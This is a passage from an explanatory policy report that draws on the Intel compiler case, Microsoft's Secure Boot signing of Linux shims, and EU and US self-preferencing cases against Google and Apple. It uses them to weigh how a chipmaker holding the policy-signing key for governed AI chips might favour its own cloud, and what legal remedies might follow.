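The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its case a month after the AMD settlement. It initially wanted Intel to give affected customers a new compiler for free and pay them to rebuild their software. The two sides settled instead, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* took effect in October 2010 without Intel admitting that it had broken the law. The order treated chips and compilers very differently.

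For processors and graphics chips, the order banned any design change that degraded a competitor's product without a real benefit to Intel's own. Intel had to prove that a change complied, and if it said a bug had caused the harm, it had to prove that too. The Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* says a theoretical benefit would not be enough, and Intel could not count a competitor's weakness as a benefit. Nobody had to show that Intel meant to cause harm.

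This rule is much easier to enforce than the one in the AMD settlement, because it puts the burden of proof on the company that has the engineers and the documents. Its weakness is that any actual benefit is enough, even a small one alongside great harm to a competitor. The FTC acknowledged that the rule involved no weighing of benefit against harm, and kept the right to bring an ordinary competition case in which a court could weigh them. The rule protected Nvidia, among others, because the FTC had also accused Intel of degrading the connections between its processors and other companies' graphics chips.

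For compilers, the order mainly required disclosure. Intel could still treat other makers' processors worse, but it had to warn customers that its compilers "may or may not optimize to the same degree" for them, and say which instruction sets were affected. It also had to set up a fund of up to $10 million for customers who had relied on Intel's statements and wanted to rebuild their programs with another company's compiler.

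| | AMD settlement | FTC rule for chips | FTC rule for compilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to | Any Intel product | Processors and graphics chips | Compilers and libraries |
| Main requirement | No deliberate impairment of AMD products | No harm to competing products without a real benefit | Disclosure of unequal treatment |
| Proof of intent | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Ended | November 2019 | October 2020 | October 2020 |

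The FTC expected that informed developers would override the dispatcher or choose another compiler. Fog, whom the FTC had asked to testify if the case went to trial, had published a way to override the dispatcher, but he doubted that commercial developers would want to depend on undocumented features of Intel's software. He thought the order would make the problem more visible but would not solve it.

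He also saw an advantage in settling, since a trial might have lasted until the products were obsolete. Even with a settlement, the order came about seven years after the alleged redesign. An AI chip might reach the end of its useful life before a similar case gave its owner any relief.

### What changed afterwards

The legal battles changed very little at first. Intel released a new version of its compiler in September 2010, and Fog found the same dispatching as before. The only result he could see was a notice on Intel's website.

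The problem became more noticeable after 2017, when AMD introduced its Zen processors, which were strong competitors to Intel's. Puget Systems tested a 2019 version of MKL on two Zen processors, using a common type of calculation in Python. The code MKL ran by default was far slower than its newer AVX2 code, which users could turn on with an undocumented setting. OpenBLAS, a free library, was nearly as fast as MKL with that setting.

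Intel removed the setting in 2020. That August, danieldk.eu's *Intel MKL on AMD Zen* (2020) measured MKL's speed on an AMD Ryzen 3700X. The library multiplied tables of ordinary-precision numbers at 237 billion operations a second. Replacing the function that checks for an Intel chip with one that always returns "yes" raised the speed on the same chip to 852 billion, about 3.6 times as fast.

The results for high-precision numbers were more favourable to Intel. MKL already ran at 383 billion operations a second, because Intel had written code specifically for Zen chips, and the trick raised this only to 430 billion. The author thought that Intel had removed the setting because it was adding such code. That seems plausible, but in the meantime users lost an easy workaround for the functions Intel hadn't yet adapted.

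In August 2022 Fog updated *Intel's "cripple AMD" function*, a thread he had begun under the name agner (2019). Intel had switched to a new compiler based on Clang, an open-source project, and Fog found that it worked well on other makers' processors. The libraries also seemed fair when used with the new compiler, although Intel said only that MKL's performance on other chips "can vary".

By then the AMD settlement and the FTC order had both expired. Intel said it had switched because the new compiler worked faster and optimised better. Fog suggested that Intel's old compiler had also become too expensive to maintain, that free ones had overtaken it, and that the controversy had damaged Intel's image. Competition from free software probably did more to end the unequal treatment than either legal agreement, though the publicity from the lawsuits may have helped.

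### How far the comparison goes

The Intel case shows that a chipmaker can disadvantage competitors through a technical tool for years while offering a reasonable-sounding explanation. It also shows that a federal investigation can leave open whether a slowdown was deliberate. Both problems would probably arise with a policy update that slowed some customers' chips.

But Intel's targets were other chipmakers, whereas a vendor would use a policy key against its own customers, who, unlike AMD, could threaten to take their next order elsewhere. The case is therefore better evidence of how a vendor could hide favouritism than of whether it would risk disadvantaging a customer.

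Developers who disliked Intel's dispatcher could switch compilers, though some had no good replacement for the maths libraries. They could also patch the dispatcher or keep an old version that suited them. Fog heard rumours in 2020 that Matlab would stay with the last MKL that had the undocumented setting. None of these options would work against a compulsory policy update, which a chip's owner can't alter or delay for long. A notice like the one the FTC required would also help that owner much less, because the FTC's remedy relied on customers being able to choose an alternative.

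One advantage of a policy update over a compiler is that the signer could correct it quickly. Developers had copied Intel's libraries into thousands of separate programs, and each program kept its old code until somebody rebuilt it, which is why Mathcad was still using a six-year-old dispatcher in 2010. If a regulator ordered a vendor to remove an unfair rule from governed chips, a replacement policy could reach all of them within one renewal period.

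Unfair treatment might be harder to prove with governed AI chips, however. Fog could run paired tests because the VIA Nano's name was only a piece of text that he could change. A governed AI chip would have a secret identity key, so an outside investigator could not make a competitor's chip identify itself as one from the vendor's own cloud without help from whoever controlled the keys, which might well be the vendor.

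## What happened when Microsoft held the signing keys that rival systems needed?

Microsoft has signed software for its competitors since 2012. Most new PCs will start an operating system only if its first program has a signature they accept, and Microsoft's is the only signature that nearly all of them accept. Linux, a free operating system that competes with Windows, therefore needs Microsoft's approval to start on a typical PC with its factory settings. This arrangement is the closest existing parallel to a chipmaker signing policy updates for its competitors.

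### How a PC decides what to start

When someone turns on a PC, the firmware runs first and loads a *boot loader*, a small program that starts the operating system. Malware that replaces the boot loader runs before any antivirus software and can hide from it. *Secure Boot*, a feature of the UEFI standard for PC firmware, guards against this by checking programs before they run. According to the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware keeps four stores of keys and hashes.

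| Store | Purpose | Who normally supplies the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | Approves changes to the key exchange keys | The PC's maker |
| Key exchange keys | Approve changes to the two lists below | Microsoft and the PC's maker |
| Allow list | Identifies software that may run | Mostly Microsoft, plus the PC's maker |
| Deny list | Identifies software that must not run | Mostly Microsoft |

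The firmware blocks anything that matches the deny list. It runs other programs only if they match the allow list, so it also blocks software that is on neither list. The boot loader then usually checks the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, before starting it.

PC makers wanted Microsoft to certify their machines for Windows 8, and Microsoft's *Secure Boot* lists trusting Microsoft's certificates as one of the conditions. The UEFI standard itself gives Microsoft no special role, and Linux developers could have set up their own signing service. But they would have had to persuade every PC maker to include their key, and they would also have had to pay for identity checks, key security and revocation, according to a comment by Matthew Garrett, then a developer at the Linux company Red Hat, collected in LWN's *Fedora, secure boot, and an insecure future* (2012).

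Instead, they wrote a very small boot loader called the *shim*. Garrett, who blogs as mjg59, described the process in October 2012. The team that makes a *distribution* (a packaged version of Linux, such as Fedora or Ubuntu) buys a certificate that proves its identity, agrees to Microsoft's contracts and submits its shim. Microsoft adds a signature to the end of the file and sends it back. The shim contains the distribution's own public key, so the team can sign later versions of the main boot loader and kernel itself. It needs a new signature from Microsoft only when the shim changes.

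### The dispute of 2011 and 2012

In September 2011, before the shim existed, Garrett warned that a PC with only Microsoft's and its maker's keys would not start an ordinary copy of Linux. Nothing suggested that Microsoft would forbid an off switch, but he expected some PC makers to leave it out because they supplied as few firmware features as they could. He thought it was "probably not worth panicking yet".

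In *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*, Microsoft's Tony Mangefeste replied that "the customer is in control of their PC". He showed a Samsung tablet on which the owner could turn Secure Boot off, but said PC makers were free to choose how to support this. Some had already told Red Hat they would not offer the option, according to OSnews' *Microsoft Responds to Secure Boot*.

By January 2012, Microsoft's certification rules required that owners of PCs with x86 processors be able to switch Secure Boot off, or keep it on and add their own signatures. Later that year, Garrett told a Linux conference that things were not as bad as he had first thought (Edge, 2012, in *LSS*). Ubuntu supported Secure Boot by October 2012, the month Windows 8 went on sale, and Fedora followed the following January.

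The original plan looks more like indifference to Linux than an attack on it. Secure Boot dealt with a real threat, and a PC that couldn't turn it off would also have inconvenienced people who wanted an older version of Windows. Williamson (2012), in *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices*, suggested that Microsoft did not want to anger those customers. If so, Linux users got the option to turn Secure Boot off partly because some Windows users needed it too. Williamson also thought that Microsoft, with about 90% of the market for PC operating systems, had to worry about competition authorities.

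### The opposite rule for Arm

By contrast, Microsoft required that owners of Windows 8 devices with Arm processors, the kind used in most phones and tablets, be unable to switch Secure Boot off or add keys. Garrett said Fedora would not support Secure Boot on these devices, because it wanted a guarantee that users could run what they liked. He also doubted that the devices would trust the key Microsoft used to sign other companies' software. If they did not, a shim signed with that key would not have started.

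Williamson, writing for the Software Freedom Law Center, argued that the restriction had nothing to do with security. He reasoned that Microsoft would not have required x86 PCs to let owners add keys if doing so was dangerous. He pointed out that on Arm, Microsoft had no users of older Windows versions to protect, and its share of the mobile market was too small to worry regulators.

Microsoft had an ordinary commercial reason to lock the devices. It was trying to compete with the iPad, which Apple sold as a finished appliance that ran only Apple's system. But that is not a security reason, and Williamson's comparison with x86 is hard to rebut. This episode looks more like favouritism than any other in Microsoft's record. It did little damage, since few people bought the tablets and anyone who wanted a different system could easily buy a different device.

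### The complaint to the European Commission

In March 2013 Hispalinux, a Spanish association of about 8,000 Linux users and developers, filed a 14-page complaint against Microsoft with the European Commission. It called Secure Boot an "obstruction mechanism", according to iTnews' *Linux users file EU complaint against Microsoft*. Silicon UK's *Linux Users In Spain File An Official Complaint Against Microsoft* reported that Microsoft said Secure Boot was simply a security feature and promised to cooperate with any investigation.

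The Commission had already given a provisional view that January, when the competition commissioner said in answer to a *Parliamentary question* (Almunia, 2013) that he had no evidence of a breach of EU law. He relied in particular on PC makers' freedom to give users an off switch.

ID.nl's *Fresh antitrust complaint about Windows Secure Boot* reports that Microsoft filed a formal response in early 2014, which Hispalinux called "full of inaccuracies and falsehoods" and rebutted. Hispalinux was still waiting for news when Microsoft stopped requiring PCs certified for Windows 10, released in 2015, to let users turn Secure Boot off. Hispalinux said it had predicted exactly this change. The Commission said only that its assessment was continuing, and no decision is publicly known.

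The change for Windows 10 mattered less than Hispalinux feared. *Managing EFI Boot Loaders for Linux*, an online guide, says that as far as its author knows, every manufacturer still lets owners of ordinary PCs turn Secure Boot off. But the owners' right to do so had come from Microsoft's certification rules, and Microsoft could withdraw it by rewriting them. By the time of the change, the complaint had been open for about two years. In that time, a chip whose policy is updated every three months would go through eight updates.

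### New laptops that started only Windows

In 2022 Garrett tried to start Linux from a USB stick on a new Lenovo ThinkPad Z13, but it failed "for no obvious reason". Microsoft signs Windows under one certificate and other companies' software, including shims, under another. The laptop had this *third-party* certificate turned off by default. The OMG! Linux article *Lenovo's new AMD Thinkpads only boot Windows by default* blamed Lenovo, but according to a Lenovo guide, Microsoft had required this default since the start of 2022 on "Secured-core" PCs, which have extra protection. Owners could turn the certificate on in the firmware settings.

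Microsoft's reason was that trusting the third-party certificate means trusting the boot loaders of every Linux distribution, while a customer may want only one distribution or none. Garrett replied that the default "provides no security benefit" and made it harder for people to run the system they wanted.

Garrett seems to have overstated his case. In 2020 researchers had disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the main boot loader in most Linux distributions. An attacker could copy a signed shim and a flawed GRUB onto a PC that had never run Linux, and the PC would trust them. Turning off the third-party certificate stops that attack, but it doesn't protect against flaws in Microsoft's own boot loader, such as the one exploited by the BlackLotus malware.

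Microsoft had a real security reason for a default that also discouraged people from trying Linux. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered to the company. But a message explaining why the laptop hadn't started, and which setting to change, would not have weakened security. A company that cared about Linux users would probably have asked PC makers to show one.

### The update of August 2024

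After BootHole, blocking each flawed copy of GRUB separately filled the deny lists on some older PCs. Linux developers and Microsoft worked on a more compact method, called SBAT. Each boot program carries a generation number, which its developers raise when they fix a serious flaw. The PC stores the lowest acceptable number, and the shim blocks any program with a lower number.

In August 2024 a Windows update raised that minimum to block versions of GRUB with a flaw made public in 2022. Microsoft meant the update to skip *dual-boot* machines, which have both Windows and Linux installed, but its check missed some of them. On those machines Windows still started, but Linux stopped with the message "Something has gone seriously wrong".

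This was a testing failure, and Microsoft's attempt to skip dual-boot machines is good evidence that it wasn't trying to break Linux. Some distributions shared the blame because they were slow to ship a GRUB with a higher number. Microsoft left the setting out of its September update but did not declare the problem fixed until May 2025. In the meantime, owners could switch Secure Boot off, start Linux, delete the setting and switch Secure Boot on again.

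Microsoft had been more careful with its own software than with Linux. Fixing the Windows flaw behind BlackLotus meant blocking old Windows boot loaders, and Microsoft warned in *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* that this could cause problems on some machines, so its July 2024 updates included the fix but left it off. A month later, Microsoft blocked old Linux boot loaders by default.

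The two cases differ because Microsoft thought the second block would reach only PCs without Linux, where it should have been harmless. Still, Microsoft let customers test the change first when a mistake would have stopped Windows from starting, but relied on its own check when a mistake would stop Linux.

### The certificates that expired in 2026

The third-party certificate that Microsoft had used since 2011 expired on 27 June 2026. Steve McIntyre works on Secure Boot for Debian and is one of the developers who review shims before Microsoft signs them. McIntyre (2026), in *It's dead, Jim!*, says a common rule of thumb is to start replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new certificates in 2023 but did not start signing shims with the new third-party one until October 2025, eight months before the old one expired.

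By then some new PCs trusted only the new certificates, so they rejected every existing shim, while many older PCs trusted only the old ones. Microsoft sent each distribution two signed copies of its shim, one for each certificate, and developers worked out how to put both signatures on a single file.

Microsoft's July 2024 updates included a fix for BlackLotus and a Windows boot loader signed under a new certificate, about 15 months before any Linux shim had an equivalent signature. Microsoft had an urgent reason to do this for Windows and no comparably urgent reason to do it for Linux, so the delay looks more like neglect than favouritism.

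Near the deadline, Microsoft was helpful. It promised to keep signing with the old certificate until the last day, and it returned some shims in less than a day. Distributions had been slow too, and in May McIntyre was surprised by how few had applied. After he began chasing them, the review team accepted 21 shims before the deadline.

Even specialists struggled to find out what would happen and when. Edge (2025) told readers of the Linux news site LWN, in *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration*, that the key they relied on would expire in September 2025. Garrett, in *Secure boot certificate rollover is real but probably won't hurt you*, called this "either misleading or just plain wrong", but conceded that there was no good source of truth.

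Getting the new certificates onto old PCs was a separate problem. Windows installs them on dual-boot machines, including the certificates Linux relies on, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio (2025). But Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* says Windows adds the new third-party certificate only if the old one is already on the allow list. In the Microsoft forum thread *Post-expiration behavior for 3rd Party / Option ROM CAs*, a customer pointed out that many Secured-core PCs would therefore never receive it. The 2022 default was still causing trouble for Linux users four years later.

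Owners without Windows depended on Linux update tools and on their PC's maker. Edge reported that at least one maker had lost the private half of its platform key, so it could no longer approve changes in the normal way.

### Why an AI chip could not offer the same way out

Linux distributions never lost access to ordinary PCs, but they have had to follow Microsoft's timetable and put up with its mistakes. The case is fairly weak evidence that other signers would show restraint, because Microsoft has had little reason to block Linux. Linux has never seriously threatened Windows on desktop PCs, and many of Microsoft's own cloud customers run it, so Microsoft has reasons to want it to start securely. A chipmaker might show less restraint towards a lab or cloud provider that was taking business from the chipmaker's own.

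Garrett argued early on, in *Management of UEFI secure booting*, that the fundamental question was whether owners could manage their own keys. Few do, and Linux users commenting on Edge's 2025 article called it rare. But owners benefit from having the option even if they never use it. If Microsoft refused to sign a shim, the distribution could tell its users to add its key or turn Secure Boot off. Microsoft would then have lost control over what those PCs started and still faced the competitor, so it had less to gain by refusing.

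Secure Boot can give owners this right because it is meant to protect them from other people. The NSA describes Secure Boot's goal as allowing only software that the system's owner trusts. A policy key on an AI chip would instead be meant to hold owners to rules they might prefer to break. If a data centre or a smuggler could add their own key to the guarantee processor's list, they could sign a ruleset with no limits and install it.

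Some narrower rights might be workable. A chip could accept owners' keys for rules stricter than the official ones, but that would not help a company that already finds the official rules unfair. It could also let an owner leave the scheme openly. The chip would then run anything but could no longer attest that it was following the rules, and customers or regulators could decide whether to accept it. This would suit a scheme in which developers want to prove something about their work, but it would not stop anyone who had no need to, including most of the people that enforcement is meant for. Under compulsory enforcement, protecting owners would depend on having someone other than the chipmaker hold or share the policy key.

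Expiry is the other big difference between Secure Boot and governed AI chips. PC firmware generally ignores the dates on Secure Boot certificates, so a shim that Microsoft signed years ago still starts on a machine that trusts the old certificate. In a comment on Edge's article, a developer writing as pjones said it would be "a total disaster" if PCs enforced the dates, because graphics and network cards would stop working during start-up as well. Microsoft could therefore be years late without stopping machines that already worked. A governed AI chip would be designed to enforce its deadline, so a signer that was a week late with a three-month renewal could unintentionally shut down a competitor's data centre.

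## What have the search and app-store cases decided about favouring one's own services?

The European Commission never announced a decision on the Spanish complaint about Secure Boot, but courts and regulators have ruled on several similar disputes over search engines and app stores. In each, a company ran something that other businesses depended on and set the terms for using it. EU law sometimes forbids such a company to treat its own services better than its rivals'. US law mostly allows this unless it creates or protects a monopoly. None of the cases involved a signing key for chips, so it is unclear how far they would apply to a policy update.

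### When is unequal treatment unlawful?

EU competition law bans companies from abusing a *dominant position*. A company is dominant if it has so much market power that it can largely ignore how its competitors and customers react. The leading case on self-preferencing, Google Shopping, concerned price comparison websites, which collect offers from online shops. Google had launched its own price comparison service, Froogle, but it did badly at first, and in 2006 Google staff wrote that "Froogle simply doesn't work".

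From 2008, Google showed its own shopping results in boxes with pictures, placed prominently on its main search page, while competing services could appear only as ordinary blue links. Google's algorithms, including one called Panda, could also move competitors' pages further down the results, but Google did not apply them to its own service. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024), the Commission objected to Google exempting its own service from its quality criteria, not to the criteria as such. A chip vendor would be doing much the same if it ran a safety check on the chips in every cloud except its own.

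The Commission had unusually good evidence that this mattered. In announcing its 2017 decision, it said that the ten results on the first page got about 95% of all clicks, and the top result on the second page about 1%. On average, even the highest-ranked competitor appeared only on page four. Google's service was getting 45 times as much traffic in the UK as when the abuse began there, while some competitors' traffic had suddenly dropped by 85% after a demotion. The Commission also concluded that competitors could not replace the lost visitors through mobile apps, direct visits or other search engines. A cloud company whose chips ran 5% slower would have much less striking figures to show a regulator.

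The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. On appeal, Google relied on a 1998 case called Bronner, in which a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had held that the larger company would have to share only if the network was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller publisher, and there was no objective reason for refusing. Google said that the Commission was in effect ordering it to share its boxes without having shown that any of these conditions was met. The judges held that Bronner did not apply, because Google already let competitors appear on its results page and the dispute was about the terms it gave them.

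This distinction would help a cloud company whose chips the vendor had slowed. Because the vendor had already sold it the chips, the company would be complaining about unequal terms rather than a refusal to sell.

The Court upheld the fine in September 2024 but did not ban self-preferencing in general. A dominant company that favours its own products does not automatically depart from "competition on the merits", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-48/22 P* (2024). Google's conduct did depart from it because of features of this market, such as how heavily competitors depended on Google's traffic and how seldom users looked past the first few results. A lower court had rejected the Commission's finding that Google had harmed competition between general search engines, because the evidence was too vague.

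#### Access to Android Auto

In February 2025 the Court ruled on a refusal of access. Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the Italian company Enel X launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging points, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused. Its own Maps app was available in cars and could also show charging points. SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking's refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025) reports that Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

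Drivers could use JuicePass on their phones, so Android Auto was hardly indispensable to it. But the Court held that the strict Bronner test, which requires indispensability, does not apply to a platform that a company created for others to use as well. Google could justify a refusal mainly by showing that no template existed for that category of app and that granting access would compromise the platform's security or integrity (Court of Justice of the European Union, press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23*, 2025). Otherwise it had to provide a template "within a reasonable period" (Crofts, *Google must grant Android Auto interoperability despite no 'indispensability,' EU court rules*, 2025). Google could charge an appropriate price for the work (Clifford Chance, *EU Court Rules*, 2025).

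*The CJEU's Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU in Alphabet and Google* (2025), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the ruling "not a straight win" for the Italian authority. Italy's highest administrative court later confirmed the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law. By the ruling's reasoning, a chipmaker that designed its chips to work with other companies' network cards would need a good reason to leave one competitor's card off its list of trusted devices, though no court has yet applied the rule to a chip.

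#### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act is stricter than ordinary competition law. It applies to *gatekeepers*, large companies that the Commission has designated because many businesses need their platforms to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than other companies' similar services. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in its search results and gave it 60 days to comply (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The favoured services included flights, hotels, translation and games. The rest of the €890 million was for a separate breach in Google's app store.

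PPC Land, a marketing news site that analysed the decision, describes a three-part test. The test is met if Google offers a service distinct from search itself, other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results, and Google treats its own service better. When Google objected that there was no evidence of harm, the Commission replied that the Act did not require any.

The Commission also considered it unequal treatment for Google to give competitors equal prominence only if they become its business partners, unless it has a good reason for requiring this. A vendor would be doing something similar if it exempted other clouds from a slow check only if they bought its certified servers.

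However, the ban would not cover a policy update. It applies only to ranking and closely related practices, and the Act's list of platforms includes cloud services and operating systems but not chips. A cloud company harmed by an update would have to rely on ordinary competition law, which would require it to prove much more.

#### The United States and Trinko

American companies have much more freedom to choose whom they deal with. The main authority is the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*. Verizon ran the local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 law required it to let competitors use that network. Competitors complained that Verizon was not filling their orders properly. Verizon paid $3 million to the federal government and $10 million to the competitors to settle the regulators' investigations. A law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T then sued, alleging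 that Verizon had deliberately treated AT&T's orders worse to drive customers away.

The Supreme Court held that Verizon's alleged conduct would not break competition law even if the allegations were true. It reasoned that forcing companies to share what they have built may discourage them from investing, and that judges are badly placed to set the terms of supply and supervise them day by day. A chipmaker that approved its own cloud's requests within an hour but took two weeks over everyone else's would be doing much the same thing Verizon was accused of.

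The Court made a narrow exception in 1985, when it ruled against a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. The company had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and wouldn't sell that owner its lift tickets even at full price. In Trinko the Court stressed that the ski company had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, which suggested that it was giving up money to hurt a competitor. The Court placed the Aspen case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

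American authorities have also looked at how Google treats specialised search sites, and reached very different conclusions. The FTC closed an investigation in January 2013 after concluding that Google could plausibly justify the changes to its results page as improvements, even if they had hurt some competitors. Ten years later, Judge Amit Mehta threw out a claim by US states that Google's results page disadvantaged sites such as Yelp and Expedia. He found no evidence that this had harmed competition in the markets at issue.

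A company can still break US law if it does more than decline to help its competitors. In 2001 an appeals court ruled against Microsoft for, among other things, designing Windows in ways that discouraged people from using a competing web browser. Microsoft was protecting its main monopoly, because the browser might have made Windows less necessary. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied two of its advertising products together, and rejected its defence that it had merely refused to deal with competitors. A cloud company suing over a policy update would want to argue that its case resembles one of these rather than Trinko.

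### What if the company says the rule is for security or privacy?

Apple has had to defend this kind of rule in several countries. Since April 2021, its App Tracking Transparency system has required apps to show users a prompt written by Apple before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Most users will probably refuse, and advertisers pay less when they can't follow people between apps. Meta estimated in early 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in sales that year.

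Apple's own apps do not show this prompt. Apple defines tracking as combining data from different companies, and says that its advertising business does not do this. Apple asks users a separate question about personalised advertising, in friendlier words.

Apple can reasonably argue that an advertiser that collects data from hundreds of unrelated apps may surprise users more than a company that uses only what it has learned through its own services. But Apple can learn a lot through its app store, user accounts and devices, so it has less need for anyone else's data. Germany's competition authority made this point in a preliminary assessment in February 2025, objecting that the strict rules did not cover Apple's own practice of combining data from across its products. A chip vendor could likewise write the same rule for everyone but define the risky activity as something only its competitors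 do.

The French competition authority fined Apple €150 million on 31 March 2025 for the way it made apps ask users for permission to track them between April 2021 and July 2023. The authority accepted that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim, but found that Apple's implementation was neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not by itself satisfy privacy law, so app makers had to ask for consent again with their own prompts. Users therefore had to agree twice to be tracked, while a single refusal was enough to prevent it. This hurt small publishers most, because they have little data of their own and depend on data from other companies.

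The authority also compared this with how Apple treated its own apps. For a time, Apple did not ask users for consent to personalised advertising in those apps, and France's privacy regulator separately fined it €8 million for this. The privacy regulator had also advised that, with small changes, Apple's prompt alone could meet the legal requirements. This advice hurt Apple's case because it showed that users could have had the same protection with less harm to competitors.

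Italy's authority fined Apple a further €98.6 million in December 2025. Its announcement focused on the double request for consent, which the authority considered disproportionate because Apple could have let developers get consent in one step. Apple said it would appeal.

Both authorities asked whether Apple's rule burdened others more than its privacy aim required, so they did not have to prove that Apple cared more about its advertising business than about privacy. Excessive burden is much easier for an outsider to establish than motive. The same test would suit a policy update, because engineers could test whether a less burdensome check would catch the same violations.

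Policing security and privacy rules in this way may lead a company to remove a protection instead of applying it equally. Apple warned in October 2025 that pressure from European authorities might force it to withdraw the tracking prompt in Europe. If a regulator objected to an unequal safety check on AI chips, the vendor could comply by exempting everyone from the check.

#### Epic v. Apple

US courts were much more receptive to Apple's security argument in a case about its app store. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in August 2020. Apple did not allow other app stores on the iPhone, and it took a commission of up to 30% on purchases of digital goods in apps. Apple said that checking every app itself protected users from malware and fraud.

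Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided nearly all of Epic's claims in Apple's favour in 2021, and an appeals court mostly agreed in 2023. The judges applied a test in which the burden shifted between the two companies. Epic first had to show that Apple's rules harmed competition, and Apple then had to give a legitimate reason for them. The court accepted security and privacy as reasons, so Epic had to identify a less restrictive method that would work virtually as well without costing Apple much more.

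Epic suggested the method Apple uses on Macs, which can run apps from anywhere after an automated scan. The courts found that Epic had not shown this would protect iPhone users as well as human reviewers did. Gonzalez Rogers suspected an Apple executive of exaggerating the Mac's problems with malware. But Epic had to prove that its alternative would work as well, so Apple could win without showing that its own approach was the least restrictive available.

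Epic's case differs from App Tracking Transparency because Apple's restrictions applied to all outside developers, and Epic's main complaint was that it could not open a competing store. Even so, the American approach would make it hard to challenge a policy update, because the company that designed the check would know far more than its customers about which alternatives would work.

Apple did lose on one point, and Gonzalez Rogers ordered it to let developers direct users to other ways to pay. In January 2024 Apple announced that it would charge up to 27% on purchases made through those links, which left developers with almost nothing to gain after another company's processing fees. Users who followed a link also saw a full-screen warning.

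In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt of court. Internal documents showed that employees had discussed how to make the warning scarier and managers had chosen the more restrictive options to protect Apple's revenue. She found that a finance executive had lied under oath, and asked prosecutors to consider criminal charges. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but held that she had gone too far by banning all commission on those purchases.

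The warning screen alone could not prove why Apple wrote it, so the judge needed the company's messages. She got them because Apple was already under a court order. A cloud company that only suspected a chip vendor of favouritism would not have that access.

European courts will soon have to consider another security defence. In September 2026 Google appealed against two orders under the Digital Markets Act, one to share search data with competitors and the other to open parts of its Android phone system. Google said that the first would expose people's searches "without sufficient anonymization" and the second would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*. The outcome should show how much evidence a company needs to support a claim that giving competitors equal access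 would be dangerous.

### How long did the cases take, and did the remedies work?

Foundem, a small British price comparison site, complained to the European Commission about Google in November 2009. The Commission opened formal proceedings a year later, then spent much of 2013 and 2014 trying to negotiate a settlement. Foundem closed in 2016. The Commission issued its decision in June 2017, and the Court of Justice gave the final judgment in September 2024.

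| Case | Started | Latest main step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | Complaint, November 2009 | Final judgment, September 2024 | 14 years 10 months |
| App Tracking Transparency (France) | Complaint, October 2020 | Fine, March 2025 | 4 years 5 months |
| Epic v. Apple | Lawsuit, August 2020 | Contempt upheld on appeal, December 2025 | 5 years 4 months |
| Google Search under the Digital Markets Act | Investigation, March 2024 | Fine, July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
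| US search case | Lawsuit, October 2020 | Still on appeal, December 2026 | Over 6 years |

Authorities can sometimes act before a final decision, but they are reluctant to suspend a rule that has a plausible purpose. French advertisers asked for an emergency order against Apple's App Tracking Transparency before it took effect. The French authority refused in March 2021 because the system did not then appear to be abusive, but fined Apple over it four years later. If a case about AI chips took as long, a chip could spend most of its working life under an unfair rule.

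Google's response to the 2017 decision shows how a remedy can fail even after the regulator has won. Google had 90 days to comply. It began letting competing comparison services bid for places in its shopping box and said this ended the abuse. PriceRunner, a Swedish comparison service, sued for damages and argued that nothing important had changed.

A Stockholm court largely agreed in July 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?*, the court considered the box still to be Google's own comparison service. Competitors that bought places in it acted as advertising agents for shops, and hardly anyone clicked the links that identified them. Google confirmed that it had not materially changed the algorithms that demoted competitors. Their unpaid traffic stayed low, and Google declined to produce its own figures.

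The Commission told the court that it had never taken a position on whether Google had complied. So just over nine years after the decision, nobody with authority had ruled on whether the abuse had stopped. A regulator that ordered a chip vendor to rewrite an unfair rule would need to measure how competitors' chips ran afterwards, because the new rule might have the same effect as the old one.

The Patent and Market Court awarded PriceRunner the equivalent of about 14.3 billion Swedish kronor plus interest, according to its *Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner* (2026), though the company had asked for several times as much. Google disagreed with the judgment and was considering its options when Wolters Kluwer's article appeared. In November 2025 a Berlin court made a record award to Idealo, a German comparison service. Such claims may deter companies more than fines do. With interest,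 PriceRunner's award is worth about €1.74 billion, nearly four times the Commission's July 2026 fine for favouritism in search.

By PPC Land's account, that fine was about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, or roughly eleven hours of revenue. If Google continues, the Commission could take another decision and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €49 million a day for Alphabet. Ten days at the maximum rate would exceed the original fine.

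The US search case was about a different kind of conduct, Google's payments to Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Judge Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had used these deals to illegally maintain a monopoly. In September 2025 he refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement.

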